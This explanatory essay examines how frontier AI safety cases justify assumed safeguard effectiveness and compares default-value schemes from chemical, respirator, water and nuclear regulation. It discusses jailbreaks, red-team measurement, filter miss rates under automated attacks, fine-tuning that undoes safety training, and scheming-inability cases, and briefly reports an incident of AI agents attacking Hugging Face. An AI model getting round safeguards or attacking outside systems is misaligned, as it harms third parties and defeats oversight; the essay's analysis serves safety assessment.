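# How AI safety cases justify the assumed effectiveness of risk mitigations, and how long those assumptions hold

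## What a safety case is and where effectiveness figures enter it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. Since about 2024, AI developers, government institutes and academics have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. If a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, much of the argument is about mitigations, the measures that reduce the probability or severity of harm. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen its inputs and outputs with classifiers, ban accounts, monitor what the model does, and confine it in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The argument has to include an assumption about how well these mitigations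 work.

### The four parts of a safety case

Safety cases originated in British industry, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Older safety regulation mostly told companies which design rules to follow. A series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because a company could follow every rule without asking whether its plant as a whole was safe. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the system counts as unsafe until the developer has made a convincing argument that it is safe. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, which calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case".

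Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts.

- The **objective** fixes what "safe enough" means. In their illustration, risk is unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million per year, or more, of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
- The **argument** breaks that objective down into smaller claims that together imply it.
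- The **evidence** is the set of observable facts behind the claims, such as test results, expert judgements and records of company procedure.
- The **scope** sets the conditions under which the argument holds: who can use the system, which safeguards are running, and which changes would call for a new case.

The scope entries that Buhl and colleagues suggest include an assumption about a safeguard, for instance that it resists jailbreaking (getting a model to answer despite its safeguards), and a time limit, such as two years.

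Typically the developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. A safety case covers one system, whereas a safety framework is the developer's company-wide policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The case has to justify the framework's thresholds and show that the developer kept to them.

Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, although most practitioners think they are. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where the document merely rubber-stamps a decision. They also complain that writers on AI safety cases have concentrated on the moment of deployment, whereas in safety engineering the case covers a system from early design to decommissioning. This complaint is serious for mitigations because their effectiveness can change while the system is in use.

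### Inability arguments and mitigation arguments

The simplest way to argue that a model will not cause some harm is to show that it cannot. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches such an inability argument for cyberattacks. One question is whether a model lets a technical non-expert find and exploit software weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. If tests show that it does not, the claim holds "even absent any safeguards", so it does not depend on any estimate of how effective safeguards are. The argument can still fail if the test tasks are poor stand-ins for real attacks, or if the testers did not draw out everything the model can do.

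In 2024 AISI judged that arguments based on capability tests were enough for models at the time, at least for risks such as an irreversible loss of human control. Buhl and colleagues expected this to change as capabilities grew. Once a model crosses a dangerous threshold, its developer has to argue that the capability will not lead to unacceptable harm.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that, without safeguards, gives meaningful help towards a large-scale harm. The developer therefore cannot make an inability case and instead tries to show that the safeguards reduce the risk to that of a less capable model. It uses refusal training, classifiers on inputs and outputs, identity checks with account bans, cash rewards for reported jailbreaks, and daily updates that patch known jailbreaks.

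The effectiveness assumption appears in their outline of the argument. One claim is that the main evaluation "lower-bounds safeguard effectiveness", meaning that the safeguards are at least as effective in use as they were in the test. Another is that the safeguards will stay in place and keep their effectiveness for as long as the deployment lasts. If the safeguards had no effect, the conclusion would fail, because the developer has already accepted that the unprotected model is dangerous.

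This second kind of case is a mitigation argument. Researchers often call it a "control" argument when outside measures hold the model back, and a "trustworthiness" argument when the model could do harm but reliably does not. If the reason for trusting the model is that its developer trained it to behave well, the training is also a mitigation, so even a trustworthiness argument needs a figure for how often the training works.

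### The arithmetic of residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigations are counted. For misuse by people, a simple version is a product of four factors:

*residual risk = attempts per year × probability of success without the mitigation × share the mitigation fails to stop × harm per success*

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for turning test evidence into deployment decisions, uses nearly the same expression. It multiplies the probability of an attempt, the probability that the attempt succeeds given the controls, and the expected severity of a success. The version above counts attempts over a year and splits *R-BED*'s middle factor in two to show the mitigation's contribution separately. If the mitigation's effectiveness is *e*, the share it fails to stop is 1 − *e*.

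Suppose 100 people a year try to use a model for a certain kind of attack, 2% of them would succeed if the model had no safeguards, and each success does $10 million of damage. (These numbers are invented.) Without safeguards, we would expect two successes and $20 million of damage a year.

| Effectiveness | Share not stopped | Expected successes per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
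| 0% | 100% | 2 | $20 million |
| 90% | 10% | 0.2 | $2 million |
| 95% | 5% | 0.1 | $1 million |
| 99% | 1% | 0.02 | $200,000 |

Raising a mitigation's effectiveness from 90% to 99% cuts the residual risk tenfold, from one successful attack every five years to one every fifty, because the share of attempts that get through falls from 10% to 1%. An analyst who assumes 99% when the truth is 90% therefore understates the risk by a factor of ten. To make an equally large error in the number of attempts, the analyst would have to count 100 attackers where there were 1,000.

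A blocking rate per message cannot simply go into a formula that counts misuse attempts. Clymer and colleagues define an attempt as a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks, which is long enough to send a great many messages. A classifier that blocks 99% of harmful messages may therefore not stop 99% of attempts. If each message had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who sent 100 of them would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. This figure is only illustrative, because real messages are not independent and one answer is rarely enough to cause a disaster.

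The four factors also depend on one another. Srivastava points out that the number of attempts responds to the system and its controls, because a weak safeguard may attract attackers and a strong one may deter them. The people who get past a good safeguard are also probably more skilled than those who fail, in which case their successes would cause more harm than average. Some attackers would have succeeded without AI, so a developer who wants to estimate the risk the model adds must subtract what would have happened anyway. Researchers call this comparison uplift. The product of the four factors is best used to see which assumptions matter and by how much.

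### Where the figure comes from

An effectiveness figure can come from measurement, from a default value, from expert judgement, or from an assumption that nobody has written down.

Developers measure a mitigation's effectiveness by having people try to defeat it and recording what happens. In Clymer and colleagues' procedure, a red team (people whom the developer pays or otherwise rewards for beating the safeguards) tries to get the AI system to fulfill a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number fulfilled against the time spent. This shows how much effort it takes to beat the safeguards, and the developer then needs an "uplift model" to estimate risk from that effort.

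Srivastava describes a more direct method, which is to run the same tests with and without the control. In his made-up example, harm follows in 12 of 40 failures without the control and in 1 of 80 with it, a reduction of about 96%. But the samples are small, and using the unfavourable end of the uncertainty range on each side lowers the estimated reduction to about 59%. The share of harm getting through is then roughly ten times as large, which matches the difference between 90% and 99% in the table.

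A default value is a figure that a rule or standard lets assessors use for a whole class of mitigation without measuring each case. Several regulated industries use default values when they lack good data on the particular equipment or procedure.

Expert judgement fills gaps that testing leaves. Clymer and colleagues use a survey of threat specialists in their risk estimate, and they allow for judgement about ways around account bans that a red team could not legally try. But AISI notes that researchers disagree strongly about how effective specific safety methods are, so an effectiveness figure based on expert judgement may depend heavily on whom the developer asks.

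Unstated assumptions are the hardest to review. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an example from a related kind of safety case, which argues that a model is unable to scheme, or covertly pursue its own goals. Google DeepMind had listed doubts about its case but still maintained that it would hold in the near future. The reviewers inferred that the company considered the remaining risks acceptable, but they found no estimate of those risks and no reason for accepting them. A mitigation case has the same gap when a developer lists its safeguards and concludes that the risk is low, because reviewers cannot tell what value of *e* the conclusion depends on.

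Srivastava's rules would forbid this. An analyst may claim that a control reduces risk only with evidence that it works, and must record either an upper bound on the residual risk or an admission that no bound is available. He has not tested whether following such rules improves decisions.

### Figures hidden in words

Much of what AI developers say publicly about their mitigations is in words, not numbers. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that "High" means the model "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm". Google's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists "how much the risk has been reduced by mitigations" among the factors for a safety case, but the phrase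 gives no value for that reduction. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and that the judgement at each stage is whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access".

It is reasonable to state risk thresholds in words rather than numbers. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold for their template because they think nobody can yet evaluate quantitative risk thresholds for frontier AI reliably, and a number would suggest rigour that does not exist. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list quantifying confidence in an argument as an open problem. In a September 2026 post quoted in The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged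 how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

This is a good reason not to print "98.7%" in a safety case, but the case still implies a minimum effectiveness even if it doesn't state one. In the invented example, if the most anyone will tolerate is $1 million of expected harm a year, then anyone who calls the safeguards sufficient is assuming that they are at least 95% effective. The implied figure can be much higher under the fatality objective that Buhl and colleagues use as an illustration. If ten people a year made an attempt and each had a 1% chance of causing such an event without safeguards, the safeguards would have to stop 99.9999% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. Working backwards like this gives a reviewer a rough minimum to compare with test results, not an estimate of how effective the safeguards are.

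### When an assumption expires

An effectiveness assumption has expired if its figure was right when it was set but is wrong now. Suppose the safeguards in the example really did stop 99% of attempts at release, so that expected harm was $200,000 a year. Some months later, someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a single reusable method that makes the model answer as if it had no safeguards, and effectiveness drops to 80%. Expected harm is now $4 million a year, twenty times the earlier value and four times the tolerable level, but the text of the safety case is the same.

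A safeguard can become inadequate without getting worse. If the number of attempts doubles, the minimum effectiveness for staying under $1 million rises from 95% to 97.5%, so a safeguard that remains 96% effective is no longer adequate. A more capable model would also raise the minimum, because an unhindered attempt would be more likely to succeed. Clymer and colleagues note that effectiveness itself can change after deployment as the pool of adversaries grows.

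An effectiveness figure can be wrong from the start, or it can be right at first and then expire, and it can be difficult to tell afterwards which happened. In July 2026 OpenAI's own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Its sandboxes may have been adequate for earlier models but not for newer ones, or they may have had the same holes all along and no earlier model had found them. Better initial testing is the remedy for a figure that was wrong from the start, but catching one that has expired requires continued checking.

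Buhl and colleagues build such checking into the case. A developer that estimates a refusal technique's success rate should track the actual rate after deployment and name in advance the events, such as a new jailbreak, that would require an update. Srivastava would give each piece of evidence a validity period that ends on a set date or when something the evidence depends on changes, whichever comes first. Both proposals need a figure, or at least a bound, to compare with what happens in use. A developer who has written only that its safeguards are "sufficient" has not stated how far the success rate can fall before that claim becomes false.

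## How other regulated industries set default values

Engineers in older industries often have to assign a number to a mitigation's effectiveness without measurements from the place where it will be used. A chemical company cannot watch one relief valve for decades to learn how often it sticks, and an employer cannot sample the air inside every worker's mask. Standards bodies and regulators therefore publish default values and set conditions for claiming the corresponding risk reduction, or credit.

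The process industries, workplace safety, drinking water and nuclear power each have a scheme that sets default values for the effectiveness of mitigations. The schemes differ in who chooses the values and what data they use, but all specify what a user must do to claim the default credit, how to claim more, and when the claim lapses.

### Layers of protection in the process industries

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a simplified way to judge whether a plant has enough protection against one kind of accident. The analyst estimates how often a triggering event, such as a loss of cooling water, occurs and how likely each protective measure is to fail when needed, which is called its probability of failure on demand. A measure with a probability of 0.1 fails one time in ten, so it cuts the frequency of the accident tenfold.

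Chemical companies developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) in the 1990s, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, published the textbook in 2001. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) say analysts have probably performed several million LOPAs. Bridges and Dowell were principal authors of the textbook, and much of the 2026 paper criticizes how people use it.

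An early list of typical values appears in an annex to a draft of IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants. *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces the annex, which dates from November 2000.

| Protective measure | Typical probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| Ordinary control loop | 0.1 |
| Operator's response to an alarm | 0.1 |
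| Relief valve | 0.01 |
| Trained person, no stress | 0.01 |
| Person under stress | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Vessel rated above the highest possible pressure | 0.0001 or better, if the owner inspects and repairs it |

Most of the values are round powers of ten because LOPA only aims to estimate risk to within an order of magnitude. Industry committees choose them by pooling company data and judgement, and sometimes revise them. The example table in the 2001 textbook listed 0.001 for a relief valve. The committee for a follow-up book, published in 2015, concluded from industry data that 0.01 was more likely, so anyone who had relied on the first figure had probably claimed ten times too much risk reduction.

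Under the draft annex, a measure receives credit only if it cuts the risk at least tenfold and is available at least 90% of the time. It must also be specific (designed to deal with one hazardous event), dependable, independent of the other protective measures, and auditable (the plant can regularly check that it still works).

Independence is the test that analysts need to think about most. Bridges and colleagues describe companies that count a single shutdown system with two sensors and two valves as two separate systems. This lowers the calculated probability of failure, but both "systems" share one logic unit, and whatever disables one sensor may disable the other. Analysts also like to count two operators from the same shift as two protections, but under the LOPA rules, a work group can be credited only once in an accident scenario.

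IEC 61511 also limits the risk reduction a company can claim for ordinary control systems, which run the plant from day to day and are not built to safety-system standards. Ed Marszal, who has worked on the US committee for the standard since 1994, reads out the clause on a podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis. It caps the claim at a factor of 10, so a company cannot claim a probability of failure below 0.1, however good its records look. The standard also limits how often the control system may appear in one accident scenario. Marszal puts that limit at two, including any control failure that starts the accident.

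A worked example in the draft annex applies this kind of limit. A reactor has a temperature control loop that would shut off the steam if the reactor overheated, and the production staff have never seen it fail. The LOPA team still assigns it a failure probability of 0.1, because the annex allows nothing lower for a control system. For accidents that begin with a failure of the steam control loop, the team gives the control system no credit, because broken equipment cannot be expected to stop the accident it caused.

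A company can claim more in two ways. It can design and manage its control system to the full requirements of IEC 61511, which removes the cap of 10. For other equipment, it can justify a better value with its own data. Bridges and colleagues insist that anyone who uses a better value than the published one must defend it statistically and in writing. They have seen plant staff get this wrong by leaving out failures that were found and fixed before anything happened, ignoring parts of the system that can also fail, or using too few years of operation to calculate a meaningful failure rate.

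The relief valve in the draft's example shows how little one plant's history can prove. The plant had tested the valve yearly for 15 years without finding a blockage. At 95% confidence, that record is still compatible with a failure rate as high as one in five years, which would make the valve about ten times less reliable than the 0.01 the team assigned to it. The team is relying on experience with relief valves in general, and the plant's record only shows that this valve is not obviously worse than the rest.

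Experience can also mislead if the analyst counts only failures of the device itself and leaves out the equipment around it. Many relief valves have block valves on either side, which maintenance workers close when they remove the relief valve. In studies shared by several companies, the relief valves themselves had failure probabilities of 0.001 to 0.02, but the probability that someone had accidentally left a block valve closed was about 0.01 to 0.04, even where a tag said to keep it open. The 2015 committee decided that analysts should assume a failure probability of 0.1 for a relief valve with block valves until an independent audit shows that workers at the site leave a block valve closed less than 0.5% of the time. The site can instead install a more reliable arrangement, such as two relief valves joined by a three-way valve that always leaves a path open.

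Bridges and colleagues make the same complaint about the standards for instrumented shutdown systems, which count instrument failures but not human errors such as leaving the system in bypass or miscalibrating several sensors in the same way. They argue that these errors can lower a system from the standards' third integrity level to the first, a roughly 100-fold drop in reliability.

Plants may credit a measure with reducing risk only while they maintain it well enough to deliver that reduction. If a plant's own tests show that a particular valve keeps failing, those results override the published value. The same rule applies to measures that rely on people. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, a paper for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, says that the success of an operator's response to an alarm depends on the time available, training, human factors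 and the alarm's reliability. *Human IPLs and HEP IPLs* (2026) calls for testing and periodic refresher training to confirm that operators succeed often enough. According to Bridges and colleagues, most companies test their equipment but have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms.

They also often see analysts "cook" the calculation when the risk comes out above the tolerable level, adding further probabilities such as the chance that nobody will be standing nearby. Their own guidance allows a value of 0.1 for a remote area, but they warn that such estimates have usually been wrong in real catastrophes, because people are often there trying to fix the problem. In their consultancy's experience, however, the industry has tended to overestimate risk and buy safety systems it did not need, because the method is conservative.

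### The proof-test formula

The value assigned to a protective device depends heavily on how often someone tests it. A shutdown valve may sit idle for years, and if it seizes, nobody will notice until the next test or the next emergency. Engineers call the periodic check a proof test.

Suppose that the device fails at a constant rate, written *λ*, and that each test finds any failure and leads to an immediate repair. Right after a test the device works. After a time *t* the probability that it has failed is about *λt*, as long as that number is small. If *T* is the interval between tests, the probability climbs in a nearly straight line from zero to about *λT* and then drops back to zero. Its average is half the peak:

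*average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T ÷ 2*

A device that fails on average once in ten years has a failure rate *λ* of 0.1 a year. Course material from Purdue University lists the same rate for the failure of an ordinary control loop. Testing the device every year gives an average probability of failure of 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.05, and testing it every two years gives 0.1 × 2 ÷ 2 = 0.1, which is the default for a control loop.

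| Test interval | Formula | Exact average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 2 years | 0.10 | 0.094 |
| 5 years | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 10 years | 0.50 | 0.37 |

The formula slightly overstates the probability of failure, and the gap grows with the test interval, but the error is on the safe side. The device is the same in every row of the table. If a plant claims a failure probability of 0.1 based on tests every two years, then cuts its maintenance budget and tests every five, the true probability more than doubles even though the equipment and the paperwork have not changed.

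Two of the assumptions are questionable. One is that emergencies are equally likely at any point between tests. With a two-year interval, the probability that the device has failed is about 0.18 just before the test, so the average understates the risk for a plant whose emergencies tend to come late in the cycle.

The other assumption is that the test finds every failure. Suppose a yearly test catches 90% of failures and the remaining 10% stay hidden until a full overhaul every ten years. The detectable failures contribute 0.09 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.045, and the hidden ones contribute 0.01 × 10 ÷ 2 = 0.05. The total is 0.095, nearly twice the 0.05 that the simple formula gives for yearly testing. More than half of that total comes from failures that the yearly test cannot detect, so testing more often would barely reduce that part.

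### Assigned protection factors for respirators

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets default values for respirators by regulation, called assigned protection factors. Each factor is roughly the ratio of a contaminant's concentration outside the mask to its concentration inside. A factor of 10 means that the concentration in the air the wearer breathes should be no more than a tenth of that in the surrounding air.

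OSHA added the current factors to its respirator standard in a 2006 rule, *Assigned Protection Factors*, after reviewing measurements on people at work and tests in chambers that simulate work. They replaced the respirator-selection rules in nearly all of its older standards for particular substances. The main classes, as they appear in OSHA's *Respiratory protection* standard, are these:

| Respirator | Assigned protection factor |
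|---|---|
| Half mask with filters | 10 |
| Full facepiece with filters | 50 |
| Powered air-purifying, loose-fitting facepiece | 25 |
| Powered air-purifying, full facepiece | 1,000 |
| Self-contained breathing apparatus, positive pressure, full facepiece | 10,000 |

Respirator researchers conventionally tie an assigned protection factor to the fifth percentile of the protection they measure on workers, rather than the average, so that about 95% of properly fitted and trained wearers get at least that much. As a hypothetical example, if half masks gave the typical wearer a factor of 100 but one wearer in twenty got less than 12, a sensible default would be 10. OSHA defines the factor as the level of protection that a class of respirator "is expected to provide" when the employer runs a continuing, effective respirator programme, but the definition doesn't specify a percentile.

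A half mask with a high-efficiency filter has an assigned factor of only 10, although the filter removes at least 99.97% of fine test particles, which by itself would correspond to a factor of more than 3,000. The assigned factor is lower because air leaks in around the edges, people move and talk, and straps work loose. OSHA bases the factor on the protection people get when wearing the mask, much as the LOPA committee accounted for attached block valves when it set the credit for relief valves.

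Employers multiply the factor by the legal exposure limit to find the highest concentration in which an employee may use that type of respirator. If the limit for a dust were 1 milligram per cubic metre, employees could wear a half mask, which has a factor of 10, in concentrations up to 10 milligrams per cubic metre. This calculation does not apply at concentrations that are immediately dangerous to life or health, where employers must use particular types of air-supplying equipment. An employer that cannot reasonably estimate the exposure must treat the air as immediately dangerous and use that equipment.

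The notes to OSHA's table make the factors valid only if the employer has a written programme that covers the choice of respirators, medical evaluation, fit testing, training, maintenance and regular checks that the programme works. Nobody with a beard that gets between the seal and the skin may wear a tight-fitting mask.

The fit test has its own safety margin. When testers measure leakage numerically, a half mask must reach a fit factor of at least 100 on the individual wearer, and a full facepiece at least 500. Both are ten times the protection factor that the employer may then claim for the filtering version of the mask. It makes sense that OSHA does not treat the test result as the protection someone gets over a full shift, because the test is short and the wearer is paying attention.

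Powered and supplied-air respirators with a helmet or hood have a default protection factor of 25, but an employer may use 1,000 if the manufacturer has test evidence that they perform at that level or better. OSHA suggests a study in a real or simulated workplace, or equivalent testing. The fortyfold difference gives manufacturers a good reason to do the testing.

OSHA requires employers to repeat respirator fit tests every year. They must also repeat the test when a worker switches to a different facepiece or when the worker's face changes, such as through scarring, dental changes, cosmetic surgery or an obvious change in weight. Workers must be retrained every year too. If conditions in the work area change in a way that might affect the respirator, the employer must re-evaluate whether it still works. For gases and vapours, if the cartridge has no suitable indicator, the employer must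 use data to set a replacement schedule that ensures cartridges are changed before they are used up.

### Treatment credits for drinking water

Cryptosporidium is a parasite that causes severe diarrhoea and survives ordinary chlorination. To control it, a 2006 US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulation known as LT2 requires water suppliers with more contaminated sources to provide more treatment. Suppliers earn credits from a list of options that the agency calls the microbial toolbox.

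Credits are measured in "logs", or powers of ten. A 1-log credit means the treatment removes or inactivates 90% of the parasites, 2-log means 99% and 3-log means 99.9%. Half a log is about 68%. Adding the credits for successive steps is the same as multiplying the shares of parasites that get through each step.

eCFR's *Microbial toolbox options for meeting Cryptosporidium treatment requirements*, the official online text of the regulation, fixes some credits. An approved watershed protection programme earns a 0.5-log credit. Wells that draw river water through at least 25 feet of suitable sand also earn 0.5-log, and those with at least 50 feet earn 1-log. Slow sand filtration after another filter earns 2.5-log. For chemical disinfection, EPA provides tables instead of a single number. To earn a 1-log credit at 20°C, a supplier needs a chlorine dioxide dose of 116 (concentration in milligrams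 per litre times contact time in minutes). At 5°C it needs 429, because the chemical works more slowly in cold water. The supplier must calculate its actual dose at least once a day.

Bag and cartridge filters have no fixed credit, because products vary. The manufacturer or supplier runs a challenge test, in which testers put a known quantity of the parasite, or a stand-in, into the water and count what comes out. The procedure has a conservative choice at nearly every step:

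1. Testers use full-size filters, identical to the ones that the plant will install, at the highest flow rate for which the manufacturer designed them.
2. A stand-in particle must be no easier to remove than Cryptosporidium.
3. If no particles show up in the filtered water, testers assume that the concentration is at the detection limit, not zero.
4. Testers challenge each filter when it is new, about halfway through its life and at the end, and keep only the worst of the three results.
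5. With fewer than 20 filters, the result for the whole product line is that of the worst filter. With 20 or more, it is the 10th percentile.
6. The supplier subtracts 1-log from that result, and the credit may never exceed 2-log.

In an invented example, a company tests five filters, and their worst results are 3.4, 3.3, 3.1, 3.0 and 2.8. The product line scores 2.8, the lowest of these, and subtracting 1 leaves a credit of 1.8-log. The weakest filter let through about 0.16% of the particles, but the plant must assume 1.6%, ten times as many. A product line that scored 3.8 would earn only 2-log because of the cap.

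EPA treats membranes more generously than bag filters. A membrane's credit can equal its challenge-test result with no subtraction, but only up to the level that a separate integrity test can verify on the equipment in the plant. If a membrane achieved 5-log in the challenge test but the integrity test could confirm only 4-log, the credit would be 4-log. The operator normally runs the integrity test on every membrane unit each day and must take a unit out of service if it fails. This daily check probably explains the better terms, since the operator can catch a torn membrane quickly, whereas the regulation has no such test for a bag filter.

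A supplier that thinks its treatment works better than the listed value can carry out a demonstration study. The study must follow a state-approved protocol and cover the full range of expected operating conditions. The resulting credit can be higher or lower than the listed one, so a study is risky for a supplier whose plant is only average. The supplier cannot also claim the listed credit for the same step. The state may require continuing measurements to confirm that the conditions of the study still hold.

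Suppliers can lose credits quickly. Some credits for well-run filters apply month by month, and a supplier earns them only if at least 95% of that month's cloudiness readings are low enough. For ultraviolet light, at least 95% of the month's water must pass through reactors operating within the conditions of their validation test. A manufacturer must retest a filter after any modification that could affect removal. Suppliers must report every year on their watershed plans, and states can withdraw the watershed credit from a supplier that is not carrying out its plan. A filtered system that earns less credit than it needs in any month is in violation, according to J. J. Keller Compliance Network's copy of the neighbouring section of the regulation.

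### Claim limits in nuclear safety

Nuclear operators calculate the reliability of their safety systems in detail, but regulators set a maximum reliability they will accept, called a claim limit. Unlike a default value, a claim limit applies even when the analyst has data and a calculation that support a higher figure. The cap on control systems in IEC 61511 is also a claim limit.

In its Safety Assessment Principles for inspectors, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) addresses common-cause failure, where several supposedly separate parts fail at once for one shared reason. An operator might calculate that four identical pumps will almost never fail together, but a shared design fault or maintenance error could disable them all. ONR generally advises that operators should not claim better than one such failure in 100,000 demands. It presents this figure as a judgement about the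 most that current data and methods could support for a simple system, and it expects a worse figure, such as one in 10,000 or one in 1,000, for more complex or novel systems.

Software faces a tighter limit. In joint guidance, ONR and other nuclear regulators tell assessors to treat with extreme caution any claim that a single software-based system will fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Software fails when it meets a situation that its designers handled wrongly, not because it wears out. Identical copies will all fail in that situation, so adding copies does little to improve reliability. Such a low failure rate is also hard to demonstrate by testing. Supporting a rate of one in 10,000 at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure, and the hard part is knowing that the demands were realistic.

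ONR also wants two lines of argument before it accepts a claim for safety software. The developer has to show that it built the software to high standards, and someone independent has to examine and test the finished product. An operator that needs more reliability than the limit allows will usually add a second system based on different technology, such as simple hard-wired electronics. This is expensive, but it avoids relying solely on the first system, which nobody can prove to be good enough. A claim needs fresh justification after a significant change to the system, separately from the plant's periodic safety reviews.

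A similar limit applies to estimates of human error. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2005 guidance on good practice in human reliability analysis covers accidents that happen only if operators make several mistakes in a row. If three actions each have a 1% chance of failure, multiplying them gives one in a million, but the crew may have misread the situation from the start, which would make all three failures likely together. Analysts have to account for this dependence, and the guidance suggests that even after they do, the combined probability should not go below about one in 100,000. This is because analysts usually leave out some causes that would affect every action at once, such as an operator having a heart attack.

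These limits rest more on expert judgement than on statistics. Nobody has observed enough nuclear emergencies to know that one in 100,000 is a better limit than one in 300,000. The argument for having a limit anyway is that, below some level, the probability that the analysis is mistaken exceeds the probability it calculates, and more analysis of the same kind does not help.

### What the four schemes have in common

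All four schemes credit a mitigation with less than it achieves when things go well, often by a factor of ten. A half mask must score at least 100 on its fit test to earn a protection factor of 10, and a bag filter is credited with 1-log less than its test result. Ten is a convenient number and probably wasn't carefully optimised, but it gives some protection against mitigations performing worse in ordinary use than in tests.

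The credit also covers how people use the equipment, because a figure for the equipment alone would be accurate but of little use for estimating risk. Much of the difference in protection between a good filter and a half mask comes from how the mask fits and how someone wears it. In some studies of relief valves, the main weakness was a worker forgetting to reopen a block valve.

Anyone who wants to use a better figure than the default has to supply the evidence. A plant needs a written statistical defence to improve on a LOPA value, but a few failed tests are enough to remove the credit. This asymmetry seems right for a safety argument, because people who want to operate a plant have a strong incentive to find favourable data. It also means that some users pay for protection they do not need.

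Finally, the credit depends on continued checks, which need to be more frequent for mitigations that can fail quickly. Operators usually test membranes daily and calculate filter credits monthly, while fit tests are annual and a valve may go two years between proof tests. But people can copy the number without doing the checks. Bridges and colleagues call it a major problem that LOPA users pick values from a list without confirming that their own equipment achieves them or maintaining it so that it does.

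The schemes differ most in how much data supports them. Valves, masks and filters exist in large numbers, and engineers can measure how often they fail or how much they let through. Regulators of nuclear software had no comparable data, so they set a ceiling by judgement. AI safeguards are probably closer to nuclear software than to relief valves.

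## Whether default values and layering rules carry over to AI

Two rules from the older industries would make AI safety cases much easier to write, but they rest on assumptions that AI safeguards don't meet. The first rule is to give each class of mitigation a standard figure, so that any input classifier, for example, counts as stopping 90% of misuse attempts. The second is to multiply the failure rates of separate layers, so that three safeguards that each miss 10% of attempts would together let through one in a thousand.

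### The case for standard figures

A published default would make developers easier to compare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes an example of reduced risk from Google's framework, in which refusals and jailbreak resistance have made a model's risk "substantially lower" than an unprotected model's. One company might take "substantially lower" to mean half the risk and another a hundredth of it, and an outsider could not tell. If both had to start from the same figure, each would have to explain any departure from it.

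A default value would also restrain optimism. The developer usually designs the tests and wants to release the model, and choices that look innocent can change the result. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested filters that check what an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) is about to do. The filters could block an action, allow it, or refer it to a human. Changing whether a referral counted as a catch or a miss reversed five of the study's conclusions, each time in favour of the filter that referred the most. A default value would need a standard definition of failure, and someone with no stake in the release could choose both.

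Defaults help most when there is little data. A small company that has just added account bans to a new product has no record of how well they work. Without a default, it will probably assume that they work. Even a crude default is easier to challenge than an assumption nobody has written down.

### Why a class average is unreliable

Unlike relief valves, AI safeguards do not form a large population of similar devices. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed risk techniques from other industries but left out layer of protection analysis because it may be too simple for catastrophic AI risks that involve complex interactions between events. They also left out human reliability analysis because it works best for routine tasks with data on how often people make mistakes. They added that both kinds of technique might become more relevant later.

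Yang's measurements show how much one safeguard's effectiveness can vary. The main rule-based filter in the study checks each action against 174 text patterns. It missed 6.1% of the actions it should have blocked on one set of cases, but its developers had written those cases and had added rules when a case exposed a gap. It missed 52.9% on a set from technical areas that the rules did not target. A cruder list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of all the cases. A table of defaults would presumably put both filters under one heading, and a default miss rate of 10% would be cautious for the first result but far too optimistic for the other two.

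Nobody was attacking Yang's filters, but people trying to misuse an AI system look for weak spots in its safeguards. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) ran automated attacks on seven safeguards placed around small, older models with publicly available weights. The best safeguard, a classifier that screens prompts and responses, let through 3% of attempts under one attack method and 19% under another, even though the second had only a thirtieth of the search budget. Another filter stopped every prompt from one kind of attack and none from another. These percentages are weak evidence about current commercial products, but they show that a single default value can miss how much a safeguard's effectiveness depends on the attack method.

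AI developers also replace their models every few months, and a change of version can be hard to notice. In 50 of 112 batches, the provider of one language model that Yang used as a filter served a different version from the one requested. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field in the record of each call. Customers can also change a model by training it further, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, warns that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's safety training. It also says that the effectiveness of any measure may depend on the model and on how the developer makes that model available.

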